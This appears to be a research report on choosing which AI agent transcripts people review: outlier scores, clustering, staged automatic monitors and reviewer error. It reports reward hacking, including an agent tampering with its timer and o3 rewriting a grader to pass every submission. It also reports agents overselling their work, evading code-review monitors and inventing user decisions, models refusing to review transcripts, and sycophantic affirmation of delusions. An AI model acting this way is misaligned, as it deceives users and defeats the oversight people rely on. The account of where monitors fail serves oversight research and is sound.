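An agent's actions can be unusual even when its text is not. *TraceAegis* (2025) looks for abnormal behavior using only the order, inputs and outputs of an agent's tool calls. A company can log these without access to the agent's reasoning.

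One way to score a sequence of tool calls is to count how often each tool has followed the one before it in the past. If an agent has sent a payment right after reading a calendar only once in 10,000 times, that step gets a surprise score of −log(1/10,000), or 9.2. A step that happens half the time gets 0.7. Adding up the scores favors long transcripts, because 40 ordinary steps total 28, while 20 ordinary steps plus the odd payment total 23. Averaging the scores makes the payment hard to notice in a long transcript, because over 500 steps it raises the average only from 0.69 to 0.71. Ranking transcripts by their most surprising step works better, although a long transcript still has more chances to contain one.

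Simpler signs include retries, loops and failed tool calls. In *Signals*, Chen, Hafeez and Paracha (2026) combined such signs with wording in the conversation, for example when users rephrased a request or asked for a human. They drew three samples of 100 transcripts from a benchmark in which agents handle airline and retail customers played by a language model. Three experts judged whether each transcript would give a developer an idea for improving the agent, without knowing which sample it came from.

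| How the 100 transcripts were chosen | Useful to a developer | Agent failed the task |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 54 | 37 |
| At least 10 user messages | 74 | 70 |
| Behavioral signs | 82 | 52 |

The behavioral signs found the most useful transcripts, though their lead over the length filter could be chance. The length filter was better at finding failed tasks, with a lift of 1.9 compared with 1.4. Chen and colleagues note that their method will miss transcripts that are fluent and unremarkable but factually wrong.

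*Gym-Anything* (2026) analyzed 2,981 runs of agents using ordinary software. The agent abandoned the program's normal interface for a command line or another tool in 38% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. More than three quarters of all runs failed, so picking runs where the agent did this would have found failures only about 1.1 times as often as picking runs at random. If failures were rare and the same percentages held, it would find them about twice as often.

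Very long transcripts also take a long time to read. At 50 hours per million tokens, the company's roughly 167 hours of monthly review time would be enough for three transcripts of a million tokens each. Husain and Shankar (*How can I efficiently sample production traces for review?*, 2025) suggest using unusual length and retries to look for rare failures, but warn that an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. They recommend including some random transcripts in every batch.

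### Reading groups instead of individual outputs

Clustering also lets people survey a large number of conversations by reading descriptions of groups. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its system for this in 2024. According to Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, the system works in five steps:

1. A model extracts "facets" of each conversation, such as its language or the task the user wanted done.
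2. The system turns one facet, such as the task, into an embedding and groups similar conversations by k-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centers and moves the centers until the groups settle.
3. A model reads examples from each cluster and writes a title and summary.
4. The system arranges thousands of clusters under broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the result on a map, which they can color by measures such as how often a safety classifier flagged each cluster.

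Clio recovered the correct category for 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so the 10 million in the running example would cost about $4,900 at the same rate.

Tamkin and colleagues wanted to limit what people read because users tell Claude sensitive things about themselves and their businesses, and because reviewers would have to do repetitive work and might read distressing material. To protect privacy, Clio instructs its models to leave out private details, discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and has another model check the summaries. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) found in *CLIOPATRA* that private information could still leak through these layers in a local copy of the system. *Urania* (2025) offers a formal privacy guarantee by using only keywords that several conversations share.

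The size limits conflict with searching for outliers, because the most unusual outputs may also be the easiest to trace to one person. For safety work, Anthropic removes the limits and lets a small number of authorized staff trace results to accounts. Designated staff can read the conversations in a cluster that looks suspicious.

Clusters can expose misuse that no single conversation reveals. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules by itself, but the accounts were working together, and Anthropic removed them. Comparing clusters also showed that Anthropic's safety classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit content and wrongly flagged combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons.

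Clio is much less useful for finding single serious failures. Tamkin and colleagues say it wouldn't identify, for example, one case of extreme misuse. Reviewers can also miss a fairly large problem if it makes up only a small part of its cluster. Suppose the company sorts its 10 million outputs into 1,000 clusters and reads one output from each. If 500 of the serious failures are in a small cluster of 1,000 outputs, the review has a 50% chance of finding one. The company could then use its other 1,000 reviews to read the rest of the cluster and find all 500. But if the same failures are in a cluster of 10,000, the average size, the chance is 5%, about the same as for 1,000 outputs picked at random.

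Classifying conversations before clustering them can help reveal rare problems. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI models to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for ways they might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The models rated 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential to distort a user's view of reality. Clustering descriptions of the moderate and severe cases then revealed patterns such as Claude confirming users' beliefs that they were victims of organized persecution. Clustering the full set of conversations by topic would probably have hidden much of this behavior.

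Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights and has begun to let outsiders use it. Anthropic reported that teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each analyzed about 250,000 conversations in a 2026 pilot.

### Conversations in which the user's mood worsens

A user's reaction can point to a failure that is hard to see in the output itself. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI had reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened. The models then judged whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the problems they found. OpenAI used only conversations from users whose settings allowed it.

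In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. Someone reading only the code could easily have thought it was fine, but the user came back annoyed and said all the data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

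Conversations with worsening moods were about twice as likely to violate OpenAI's Model Spec. In the running example, a lift of 2 would mean reviewers find 0.4 failures a month instead of 0.2. But if 5% of outputs came from these conversations, they would contain only about 95 of the 1,000 serious failures.

The signal also misses harm when users like the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Some problems are also caught by luck. One conversation came to light because the model attributed the desperation in a plea for a gift card to the user, who had only asked for help rewriting the plea, possibly as part of a scam.

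The study is still good evidence that user reactions reveal kinds of failure a company hadn't listed in advance. But when an agent works alone for hours, there may be no user reactions to monitor.

### Why most unusual outputs are harmless

Suppose an outlier score put all 1,000 serious failures among the most unusual 1% of outputs. Of the 100,000 outputs in that group, 99% would be harmless. These might include garbled text, rare languages and strange but innocent requests. By reading 2,000 outputs chosen at random from the group, the company would find about 20 failures, a lift of 100 over sampling from all outputs, but only under very generous assumptions. It would also read the conversations of people who write in rare languages much more often than other people's.

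A broad definition of "unusual" can include most transcripts. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) treated a transcript as anomalous if it met any of several criteria, one of which was that an agent or tool ran more than once. In one dataset, 2,921 of 4,725 transcripts met at least one criterion. An agent that edits code normally runs the same tools many times, so the repetition criterion would flag almost all of its work.

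A serious failure can look ordinary. An agent that approves a fraudulent invoice may make the same tool calls, in the same order, as one that approves a real invoice. A distance measure can't distinguish the two unless the numbers it compares reflect the difference.

### Unknown unknowns

Researchers use the term "unknown unknowns" for errors that a model makes with high confidence, the kind that uncertainty sampling misses.

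In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) paid online workers to submit web pages that two classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content, would get wrong. Workers earned one cent for every five pages and up to 50 cents more for each one that a classifier misclassified, with larger rewards when the classifier was more confident. Other people checked the answers.

The design took several attempts. Workers lost track of how they were doing until the system started showing them the classifier's label immediately. They also mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, which were easier to find than offensive pages it had missed, so Attenberg and colleagues made finding the missed pages a separate task.

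In the final version, 27% of the submitted pages exposed errors in the hate-speech classifier, compared with 9% of pages in a random sample spread evenly over the classifier's confidence scores. For adult content, more than 25% of submitted pages exposed errors, compared with 16% of the sample. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had labeled an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. The errors also had enough in common for a new classifier to learn from them.

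This comparison overstates how well the workers did, because it counts only the pages they submitted and not the ones they looked at and rejected. The workers also searched the whole web for difficult cases, while an auditor can only choose among existing outputs. But if a worker discovers a kind of failure, the company can search its logs for more examples of it.

Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, selected from existing items instead. In one test, they trained a classifier on pictures of black dogs and of cats that weren't black. It learned to rely on color and confidently labeled white dogs as cats. To find these errors, Lakkaraju and colleagues grouped the images that the classifier had confidently labeled as cats, by visual features and confidence. They had a person check one image from each group, then kept choosing the group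 with the highest value of

average errors found per review + √(2 × ln t / n)

where t is the total number of reviews so far and n is the number from that group. (The full method also allows for reviewing costs and for groups that run out.) The square root is a bonus for groups that people have hardly checked. Suppose that after 100 reviews, one group has had 5 errors in 20 reviews and another none in 5. Their values are 0.93 and 1.36, so the next review goes to the group with no errors so far.

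With a budget of 20% of the confidently labeled items, this method did better than random sampling and uncertainty sampling. It also beat two outlier methods that chose the images furthest from the training data, even though it didn't use the training data. Learning from each verdict apparently helped more than knowing which images were unusual.

This method would need changes to work in the running example. With 1,000 groups, the first 1,000 reviews would go to one output from each. If one of those outputs was a serious failure, the formula would choose its group once more, but that group's bonus would then shrink so much that every other group would get another review before it was chosen again. The company reads 0.02% of its outputs, a thousandth of the share in these tests, so it should give the bonus much less weight and follow up on a serious failure at once. Lakkaraju and colleagues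 also assume that errors occur in groups and that those groups can be distinguished using the available features. They note that without these conditions, no method would beat a blind search.

### Finding rare problems nobody expected

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Anthropic couldn't foresee everything that might go wrong, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used the new ability. It used the results to improve its safety measures and act against accounts that broke its rules.

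Outlier scores can also help find problems that are too rare to show up in a random sample. Suppose 20 agents in a month copy private files to an outside server, and nobody at the company has thought to check for this. A random sample of 2,000 outputs has a 0.4% chance of including one of these transcripts. If their odd tool sequences put all 20 among the 10,000 most unusual outputs, a reviewer who reads 500 of those at random has a 64% chance of finding at least one. Choosing at random within the unusual group also prevents a single kind of oddity, such as garbled text, from filling the sample.

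The remaining 1,500 reviews could then go to outputs chosen in other ways. Once people find one of these transcripts, the company can search its logs for the same sequence of tool calls, or build a detector for it.

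## Automatic reviewers that decide what people read

A company can also have an automatic reviewer read every output and have people read only the outputs it flags. Unlike an outlier score, it looks for failures that someone has described in advance, usually in a written policy or with labeled examples. People still have time for only 2,000 reviews a month, so the automatic reviewer's mistakes largely determine what they see.

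### How false flags fill the queue

Suppose the automatic reviewer has a recall of 90%, so it flags 900 of the month's 1,000 serious failures. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it also flags about 500,000 of the 9,999,000 acceptable outputs. People who read 2,000 of these flags at random will find 2,000 × 900/500,850, or 3.6 failures. The table keeps recall at 90% and changes only the false-positive rate:

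| False-positive rate | False flags a month | Precision of the flags | Serious failures found in 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500,000 | 0.18% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.89% | 18 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 8.3% | 165 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 47% | 900 (in only 1,900 reviews) |

Even at 5%, people find 18 times as many failures as they would in a random sample. But they have to read about 557 flags to find each failure, which takes 46 hours. Reading the whole queue would take about 250 full-time reviewers.

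When nearly all the flags are false, the lift is approximately the recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9/0.05 = 18. Even perfect recall would raise the number of failures people find only from 3.6 to 4.0, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5% to 1% would multiply it by five. An automatic reviewer that caught only 45% of failures but had a 1% false-positive rate would lead people to 9 failures, compared with 4 for one that caught every failure but had a 5% false-positive rate.

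The false-positive rate therefore determines the yield until the queue is short enough for people to read all of it. This requires a rate below the share of outputs that people can read, which is 0.02% here. Below that rate, recall matters more. In the bottom row of the table, each extra percentage point of recall means ten more failures found.

How good a detector looks also depends on the base rate of failures. If a detector has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, 27% of its flags are correct when 2% of outputs are failures. At the running example's base rate, 0.18% of its flags are correct.

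The company can calculate an upper limit on the automatic reviewer's false-positive rate without labeling anything. If the reviewer flags 1,900 of 10 million outputs, the rate can't be above 0.019%, even if every flag is wrong. People can then read the flagged outputs to learn how many flags are wrong, but they won't learn how many failures the automatic reviewer missed.

### Setting the threshold

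Most automatic reviewers give each output a score, and the company flags outputs that score above a threshold it chooses. A higher threshold reduces false flags but misses more failures, so a single detector can't match every row of the table above.

Take a detector that catches 90% of failures at a 5% false-positive rate, and suppose that its scores for failures and for acceptable outputs follow normal distributions with equal spread. Its results at different thresholds would be:

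| False-positive rate | Recall | Flags a month | Serious failures found in 2,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 500,850 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 73% | 100,700 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 43% | 10,400 | 83 |
| 0.017% | 26% | 2,000 | 258 |
| 0.01% | 21% | 1,200 | 214 (in 1,200 reviews) |

The best threshold for finding failures produces exactly as many flags as people can read. If it is looser, they pick at random from a longer queue, and if it is stricter, they run out of flags. The company gets the same result by sorting outputs by score and reading from the top until the month's review time runs out.

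At the best threshold, people still don't read 742 of the 1,000 failures. Doubling the budget to 4,000 reviews would find only about 70 more failures, because the additional outputs have lower scores.

All this assumes that the scores are fine enough to sort by. According to METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), AI models that could score a transcript anywhere from 0 to 10 rarely chose a number between those two. If 100,000 outputs share the top score, the company has to choose among them at random, and with the detector in the table, people would review about 14 failures instead of 258. Scoring the tied outputs several times and averaging the results might separate some of them, at extra cost.

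### Staged review

Running a strong model on every output is expensive, so staged review starts with a cheap filter that checks everything. The outputs it flags go to a more expensive reviewer, which passes fewer of them on to another reviewer or to people.

Suppose the filter costs a tenth of a cent per output, a stronger model costs 5 cents, and an agent that investigates a case in depth costs $1. Each catches 95% of the failures that reach it. The filter wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable outputs it reads, the stronger model 1% and the agent 10%.

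| Reviewer | Outputs read | Cost | Failures passed on | False flags passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap filter | 10 million | $10,000 | 950 | 500,000 |
| Stronger model | 501,000 | $25,000 | 903 | 5,000 |
| Investigating agent | 5,900 | $5,900 | 857 | 500 |

People then read about 1,360 outputs and find 857 failures. The three automatic reviewers together cost about $41,000, while running the stronger model on all 10 million outputs would cost $500,000.

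These numbers are probably too optimistic. The 1% rate applies to outputs that the filter has already wrongly flagged, such as violent fiction or a reply to a nurse's question about lethal doses, and a stronger model may well wrongly flag them too. AI judges often make the same mistakes, as the evidence on disagreement showed. If the stronger model wrongly flagged 20% of these difficult outputs, it would pass on about 100,000 false flags. The investigating agent would then cost $101,000 instead of $5,900, and people would find about 158 failures in their 2,000 reviews. The company therefore needs to measure each reviewer's false-positive rate on the outputs that actually reach it.

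In this system, failures that the filter misses never reach the later reviewers. If it catches only 70% of 1,000 failures, people can find at most 700, however good those reviewers are. The filter should therefore have a loose threshold, since a stronger reviewer can remove its false flags afterward.

OpenAI passes its own agents' activity through four automatic layers of review, ending in an automated investigation, before people respond (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). IT Brief UK reported about 1,000 moderate alerts from OpenAI's earlier coding monitor, which covered tens of millions of runs. Even if all those alerts had been false, the false-positive rate would have been below 1 in 10,000, about what the company in the running example needs. The figures don't show how many failures the monitor missed. OpenAI also uses monitoring, alongside fixed tests and adversarial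 audits, to measure how its models behave (*How we measure alignment*, 2026).

### Tests on agent transcripts

METR had begun using AI models to check its evaluations for misbehavior, but it had no reliable labels to test them against, so it built MALT. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of them, judged 1,014 benign, and found behavior of interest in the other 1,676.

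Most of the labels concern reward hacking or sandbagging. An agent reward hacks when it exploits a flaw in the task or ignores its rules to get a better score, and sandbags when it deliberately does worse than it could.

METR found 103 natural examples of reward hacking. To find them, it looked for suspicious scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had a model classify transcripts. People then reviewed each candidate. METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging, so it instructed a model to sabotage or abandon tasks, then had another model remove mentions of those instructions from the transcripts. The dataset includes 1,505 of these staged runs.

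METR estimated that it could handle a false-positive rate of about 5%, given the usual size of an evaluation and the staff time available. At that rate, its best automatic reviewers caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. On 103 cases of reward hacking and 1,014 benign transcripts, this would mean about 90 correct flags and 51 false ones, few enough for people to review. At the same rates, the company in the running example would get 870 correct flags and 500,000 false ones. METR warns that the frequencies in MALT aren't base rates, because it sought out misbehavior.

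MALT is also too small to show whether an automatic reviewer is good enough for the running example. Even if a reviewer flagged none of the 1,014 benign transcripts, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% by the rule of three, or about 30,000 false flags a month. METR presumes that another 8,229 transcripts in the dataset are benign, but estimates that about 6% of those labels are wrong. Even a perfect reviewer could therefore appear to have a false-positive rate of around 6% on them. This is presumably one reason METR reported results only for transcripts that people had reviewed.

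The automatic reviewers missed some surprisingly basic failures. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster tampered with the clock that timed it. One of the reviewers gave this transcript a score of 0, saying the agent had made valid improvements. A transcript with the lowest possible score goes to the bottom of the queue, so people would have found this failure only by some other method.

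In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran METR's tests with GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had also tested, and three newer models: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset, of risky things agents had done for users outside tests.

At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. In one of the easier cases, OpenAI's o3 model had to build a system that could solve a programming problem. It found that it shared a software library with the program that graded it, and changed the scoring function so that every submission passed. All the automatic reviewers agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking.

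The better result on reward hacking may not come from newer models. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, reports a 98% detection rate for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the best model in METR's tests a year earlier, where the top detection rate was 87%, so the difference probably comes more from the choice of transcripts or the setup. The result on sandbagging barely changed, and it comes mostly from staged cases. METR considers many of its staged examples obvious and expects that real sandbagging could be too subtle to detect in a single transcript.

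Two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that different instructions would have worked, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. A company that uses an automatic reviewer has to decide what to do with outputs the reviewer refuses to read. Sending them all to people could make the real flags hard to find, and treating them as acceptable would leave the most alarming content unreviewed. The company would do better to send them to a different model.

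Hall and Thompson found that they had to sort through more false alarms as they tried harder to catch every real problem. OpenTools gives a figure of 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Many review teams could tolerate that, since two in five flags would be right. But the ratio depends on how common misbehavior is. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a reviewer with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 510 false alarms for every real catch.

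Hall and Thompson's view that AI auditors are better suited to measurement than to catching every case seems right for common behavior. If a behavior rises from 2% to 4% of transcripts, an automatic reviewer with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate will flag 8.4% of transcripts instead of 6.7%, which is easy to see. But if serious failures in the running example doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 a month, the number of flags would rise only from 500,850 to 501,700. A tiny change in the false-positive rate, perhaps because users started asking about different things, could easily hide that increase. The company therefore needs a very low false-positive rate to track failures this rare, just as it does to find them.

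### Severe cases in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) looked for misbehavior in about 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Transluce, which makes software for analyzing agents' behavior, produced the study. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and from Transluce's use of coding agents.

Zhang measured two behaviors, overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is. It evades monitoring when it weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission, for example by merging code that another person was supposed to approve. Cases counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious. In one severe case of overselling, a broken tool returned sixteen empty answers to an agent's questions, and the agent invented the user's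 decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow.

An AI model, Claude Opus 5, judged every session, and people spent their time improving its instructions:

1. People read individual sessions and chose the two behaviors to study. Another model drafted detailed instructions for detecting each one, and people revised them.
2. They tried the instructions on 100 random sessions, checked cases that the judge called severe, and rewrote the instructions where it was wrong. They also compared its verdicts with a small set of hand-labeled transcripts.
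3. A different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then reviewed every case flagged as severe. It had to make the strongest argument that the behavior was absent before deciding whether to overturn the verdict. People reviewed the disagreements and revised the instructions again.

This is a sensible use of disagreement, because people had to read only the sessions where one model flagged a severe problem and the other rejected the finding.

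The judge also had to quote its evidence and note where in the transcript it occurred. This can save people a lot of time when they check a flag, since they can go straight to the relevant passage instead of reading a long session from the beginning. It doesn't help with unflagged sessions, which have no quoted passage to check.

| Sessions | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
|---|---|---|
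| SWE-chat | 1.9% of 4,990 | 1.8% of 4,788 |
| Transluce's own | 0.0% of 3,671 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

At rates near 2%, a judge with a 1% false-positive rate would have produced about half of these cases by mistake. But the judge found severe monitor evasion in at most one of Transluce's own 3,671 sessions, so its false-positive rate there was at most about 0.03%. Unless SWE-chat sessions are much easier to misjudge, most of the cases it found in them are probably real.

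The checks were much better at removing false flags than at finding missed cases. At a rate of 2%, 100 random sessions contain only about two severe cases of each behavior. The skeptical model looked only at sessions the judge had already flagged, so it could lower the rates but not raise them. The judge was also instructed to call a case severe only if the transcript contained strong evidence. The true rates could therefore be higher than 2%.

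Omissions were especially hard to catch. For example, the judge had to check the entire transcript to notice that an agent had called its code ready without starting a required review. Zhang left out some behaviors, such as laziness, for similar reasons.

Almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* came from one user, possibly because that user's projects had explicit code review rules for agents to break. Without this user, the rate would probably be closer to 1%. If one account similarly produced half of a company's flags, people reading flags at random would spend half their time on what might be the same problem. They could instead read a few flags from each account first, then return to the account with the most flags once they know whether its cases are real.

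## Failures that reviewers and samples miss

The yields so far assume that reviewers recognize every serious failure they read. If they miss 30%, they would find only 12 or 13 of the 18 serious failures among 2,000 flags from a detector with a 1% false-positive rate. For this reason, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends measuring the whole chain, from gaps in AI monitoring to mistakes by human reviewers. It estimates that less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, and notes that nobody has published a test of those reviewers comparable to the tests of AI monitors. The closest evidence comes from people who search X-rays, luggage scans and other images for something rare.

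### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that the volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, people tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report one.

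Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, and the 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added ones. When six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, half of them with cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. At least one of the six found each of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and all six found seven of them, so the cancers were visible. The radiologists knew the second session was a study, which may explain part of the difference.

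People do even worse when targets are rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied players of an airport-screening game who searched for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. In the running example, serious failures make up only 0.01% of a random sample. If reviewers recognized 27% of them, the company would find one about every 18 months instead of every five months.

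Other researchers have found the effect in identity document checks, driving and airport screening, but not in every test. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions, possibly because the task was easy. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that some misses happen because people get into the habit of answering "absent" too quickly. A review form that takes a minute to fill in might prevent these misses. Reading a long transcript also differs from searching an image, so 30% is only a plausible figure for people reviewing AI outputs.

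### When the standard shifts

When failures become rare, people can also start to see failures that aren't there. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people 1,000 dots, ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue ones rarer for some participants, who then started calling purplish dots blue. Warnings, instructions to be consistent and payment for consistency didn't prevent this.

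Another of their experiments is closer to reviewing model outputs. Participants read 240 proposals for scientific studies and decided whether researchers should be allowed to carry them out. When clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

Two experiments in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* replicated the color result. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor describe limits found in earlier studies, where people's standards shifted for women's body size but not for men's, and a wider range of examples weakened or removed the effect.

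When targets are rare, feedback seems to influence whether people become more or less willing to report them. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that people who learned whether each answer was right became less willing to call an ambiguous dot a target, while people who got no feedback became more willing. *How one block of trials influences the next* also found that feedback made people more cautious about reporting rare targets, this time in pictures of skin lesions. Without feedback, there was only a slight shift the other way, which could be chance.

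Knowing that serious failures are rare may be enough to make reviewers at an AI company miss some of them. These reviewers seldom learn which failures they missed, but the lack of feedback may not make their standards stricter. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) write that feedback works partly by telling people how rare targets are, which these reviewers already know. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analyzed tests in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and noncancerous. The students knew what share was cancerous but got no feedback during the main test. When the share was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells on average.

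Both problems could affect the same team. Reviewers might overlook one destructive command in a long transcript and also start to count mildly rude replies as abuse. The second problem can hide progress. Suppose the company cuts a mild fault from 2% of outputs to 1%, while another 4% are borderline. If reviewers start counting a quarter of the borderline outputs as faults, the measured rate stays at 2%. To detect the shift, the company can keep a fixed set of borderline outputs and mix a few into the queue every month. If reviewers flag more of them than they used to, their standard has changed.

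### Fatigue and deference to AI

People also tend to go along with an automatic verdict when it is wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with AI ratings of how suspicious each one looked. The researchers deliberately made the ratings wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the AI was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

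*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes following wrong advice from overlooking problems that the system didn't flag. In a review program, reviewers would confirm a false flag by making the first mistake and pass a real failure by making the second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work.

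*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that Biro and colleagues had planted in them. This is worrying for anyone who relies on people to check AI text, but it doesn't show how many errors the doctors missed because they deferred to the AI and how many because they rushed or the errors were hard to spot.

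*Trusting the Tool* reports that having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the automatic one reduces over-reliance. Explanations from the AI can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is much easier than doing the task alone. This is another reason to have automatic reviewers quote their evidence, as Zhang did.

The evidence on fatigue is less useful. Older experiments found that people who monitor displays miss rare signals, but *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that those signals were brief. A transcript stays on the screen until the reviewer moves on. Evidence on time pressure is also mixed, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists. A company can measure fatigue among its own reviewers by planting known failures and comparing how many they catch early and late in a shift. If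 the miss rate rises from 30% to 45%, the company would need about 160 planted failures from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### Planting known failures

Many countries require airports to test baggage screeners this way, using a system called Threat Image Projection that inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. Screeners who spot the picture learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly scores fall too low have to take further training.

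Planted cases may also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for letters hidden among similar shapes. In one experiment, students found 75.6% of the real targets when 50 planted targets were added to 150 ordinary trials, up from 68.0%. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items that resembled the targets planted most often, but didn't inspect more items. False alarms did not noticeably increase.

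Students who searched for two different letters got no better at finding one when researchers planted only the other. So if an AI company plants only dangerous medical advice, its reviewers may get no better at noticing an agent that leaks files. The company could plant past incidents with the details changed and staged failures like those in METR's MALT dataset, and vary the kinds of failure from month to month.

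Planted cases take up review time. Suppose 2% of the outputs in the company's queue are serious failures. At the hit rates from this experiment, reviewers who read 2,000 real outputs with no planted cases would find 27 of the 40 failures. If a quarter of the 2,000 were planted, as in the experiment, they would read 1,500 real outputs and find 23 failures. With 100 planted cases they would find 29, but only if that smaller number raised the hit rate by as much. The benefit could also be larger in real review, because serious failures are much rarer than the targets were in the experiment.

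Planting failures is easier to justify as a way to measure how many failures reviewers miss. If they miss 18 of 60 planted failures, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of 19% to 43%. The company can then use this rate to correct its other figures. A random sample of 2,000 in which reviewers find no failures normally rules out failure rates above 0.15%, but if reviewers recognize only 70% of failures, the limit rises to about 0.21%, or 21,000 failures a month. The limit should be higher still if planted failures are easier to spot than real ones.

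Reviewers shouldn't be able to recognize the tests. Evans and colleagues gave their added mammograms fictitious names and medical histories, kept them out of official reports, and told radiologists about a test only if they tried to report an abnormal result. None of the radiologists said they had recognized one. An AI company would similarly need to make sure a planted failure doesn't get a real customer banned or end up in its failure statistics.

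### Enriching the queue

The company can also make failures seem less rare by giving reviewers a queue that contains more of them. A good detector already does this. The company can also mix randomly sampled outputs with flagged ones and hide which are which. Reviewers will then expect to find some failures, and they can't defer to the detector's verdict because they don't see it.

Epping and colleagues tested a version of this with 290 people on a commercial labeling platform. The platform mixed unlabeled cell images, 20% of which were cancerous, with images that had known answers, and gave feedback on the known ones. When the researchers raised the share of cancerous images among the known ones from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabeled set but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of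 several remedies Wolfe and colleagues had tried earlier, only short bursts of searches with frequent targets and feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms.

A more effective approach in the same study was to ask for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers and correct them with the known images. If people give a probability p, the corrected probability f satisfies

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α × ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

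where α and β come from comparing people's answers with the truth on the known images. With α = 1 and β = 1.1, an answer of 25% becomes 50%. Epping and colleagues corrected each person's answers, averaged nine of them for each image and then corrected the average. This reduced misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms, when 20% of the known images were cancerous. Majority votes of nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%.

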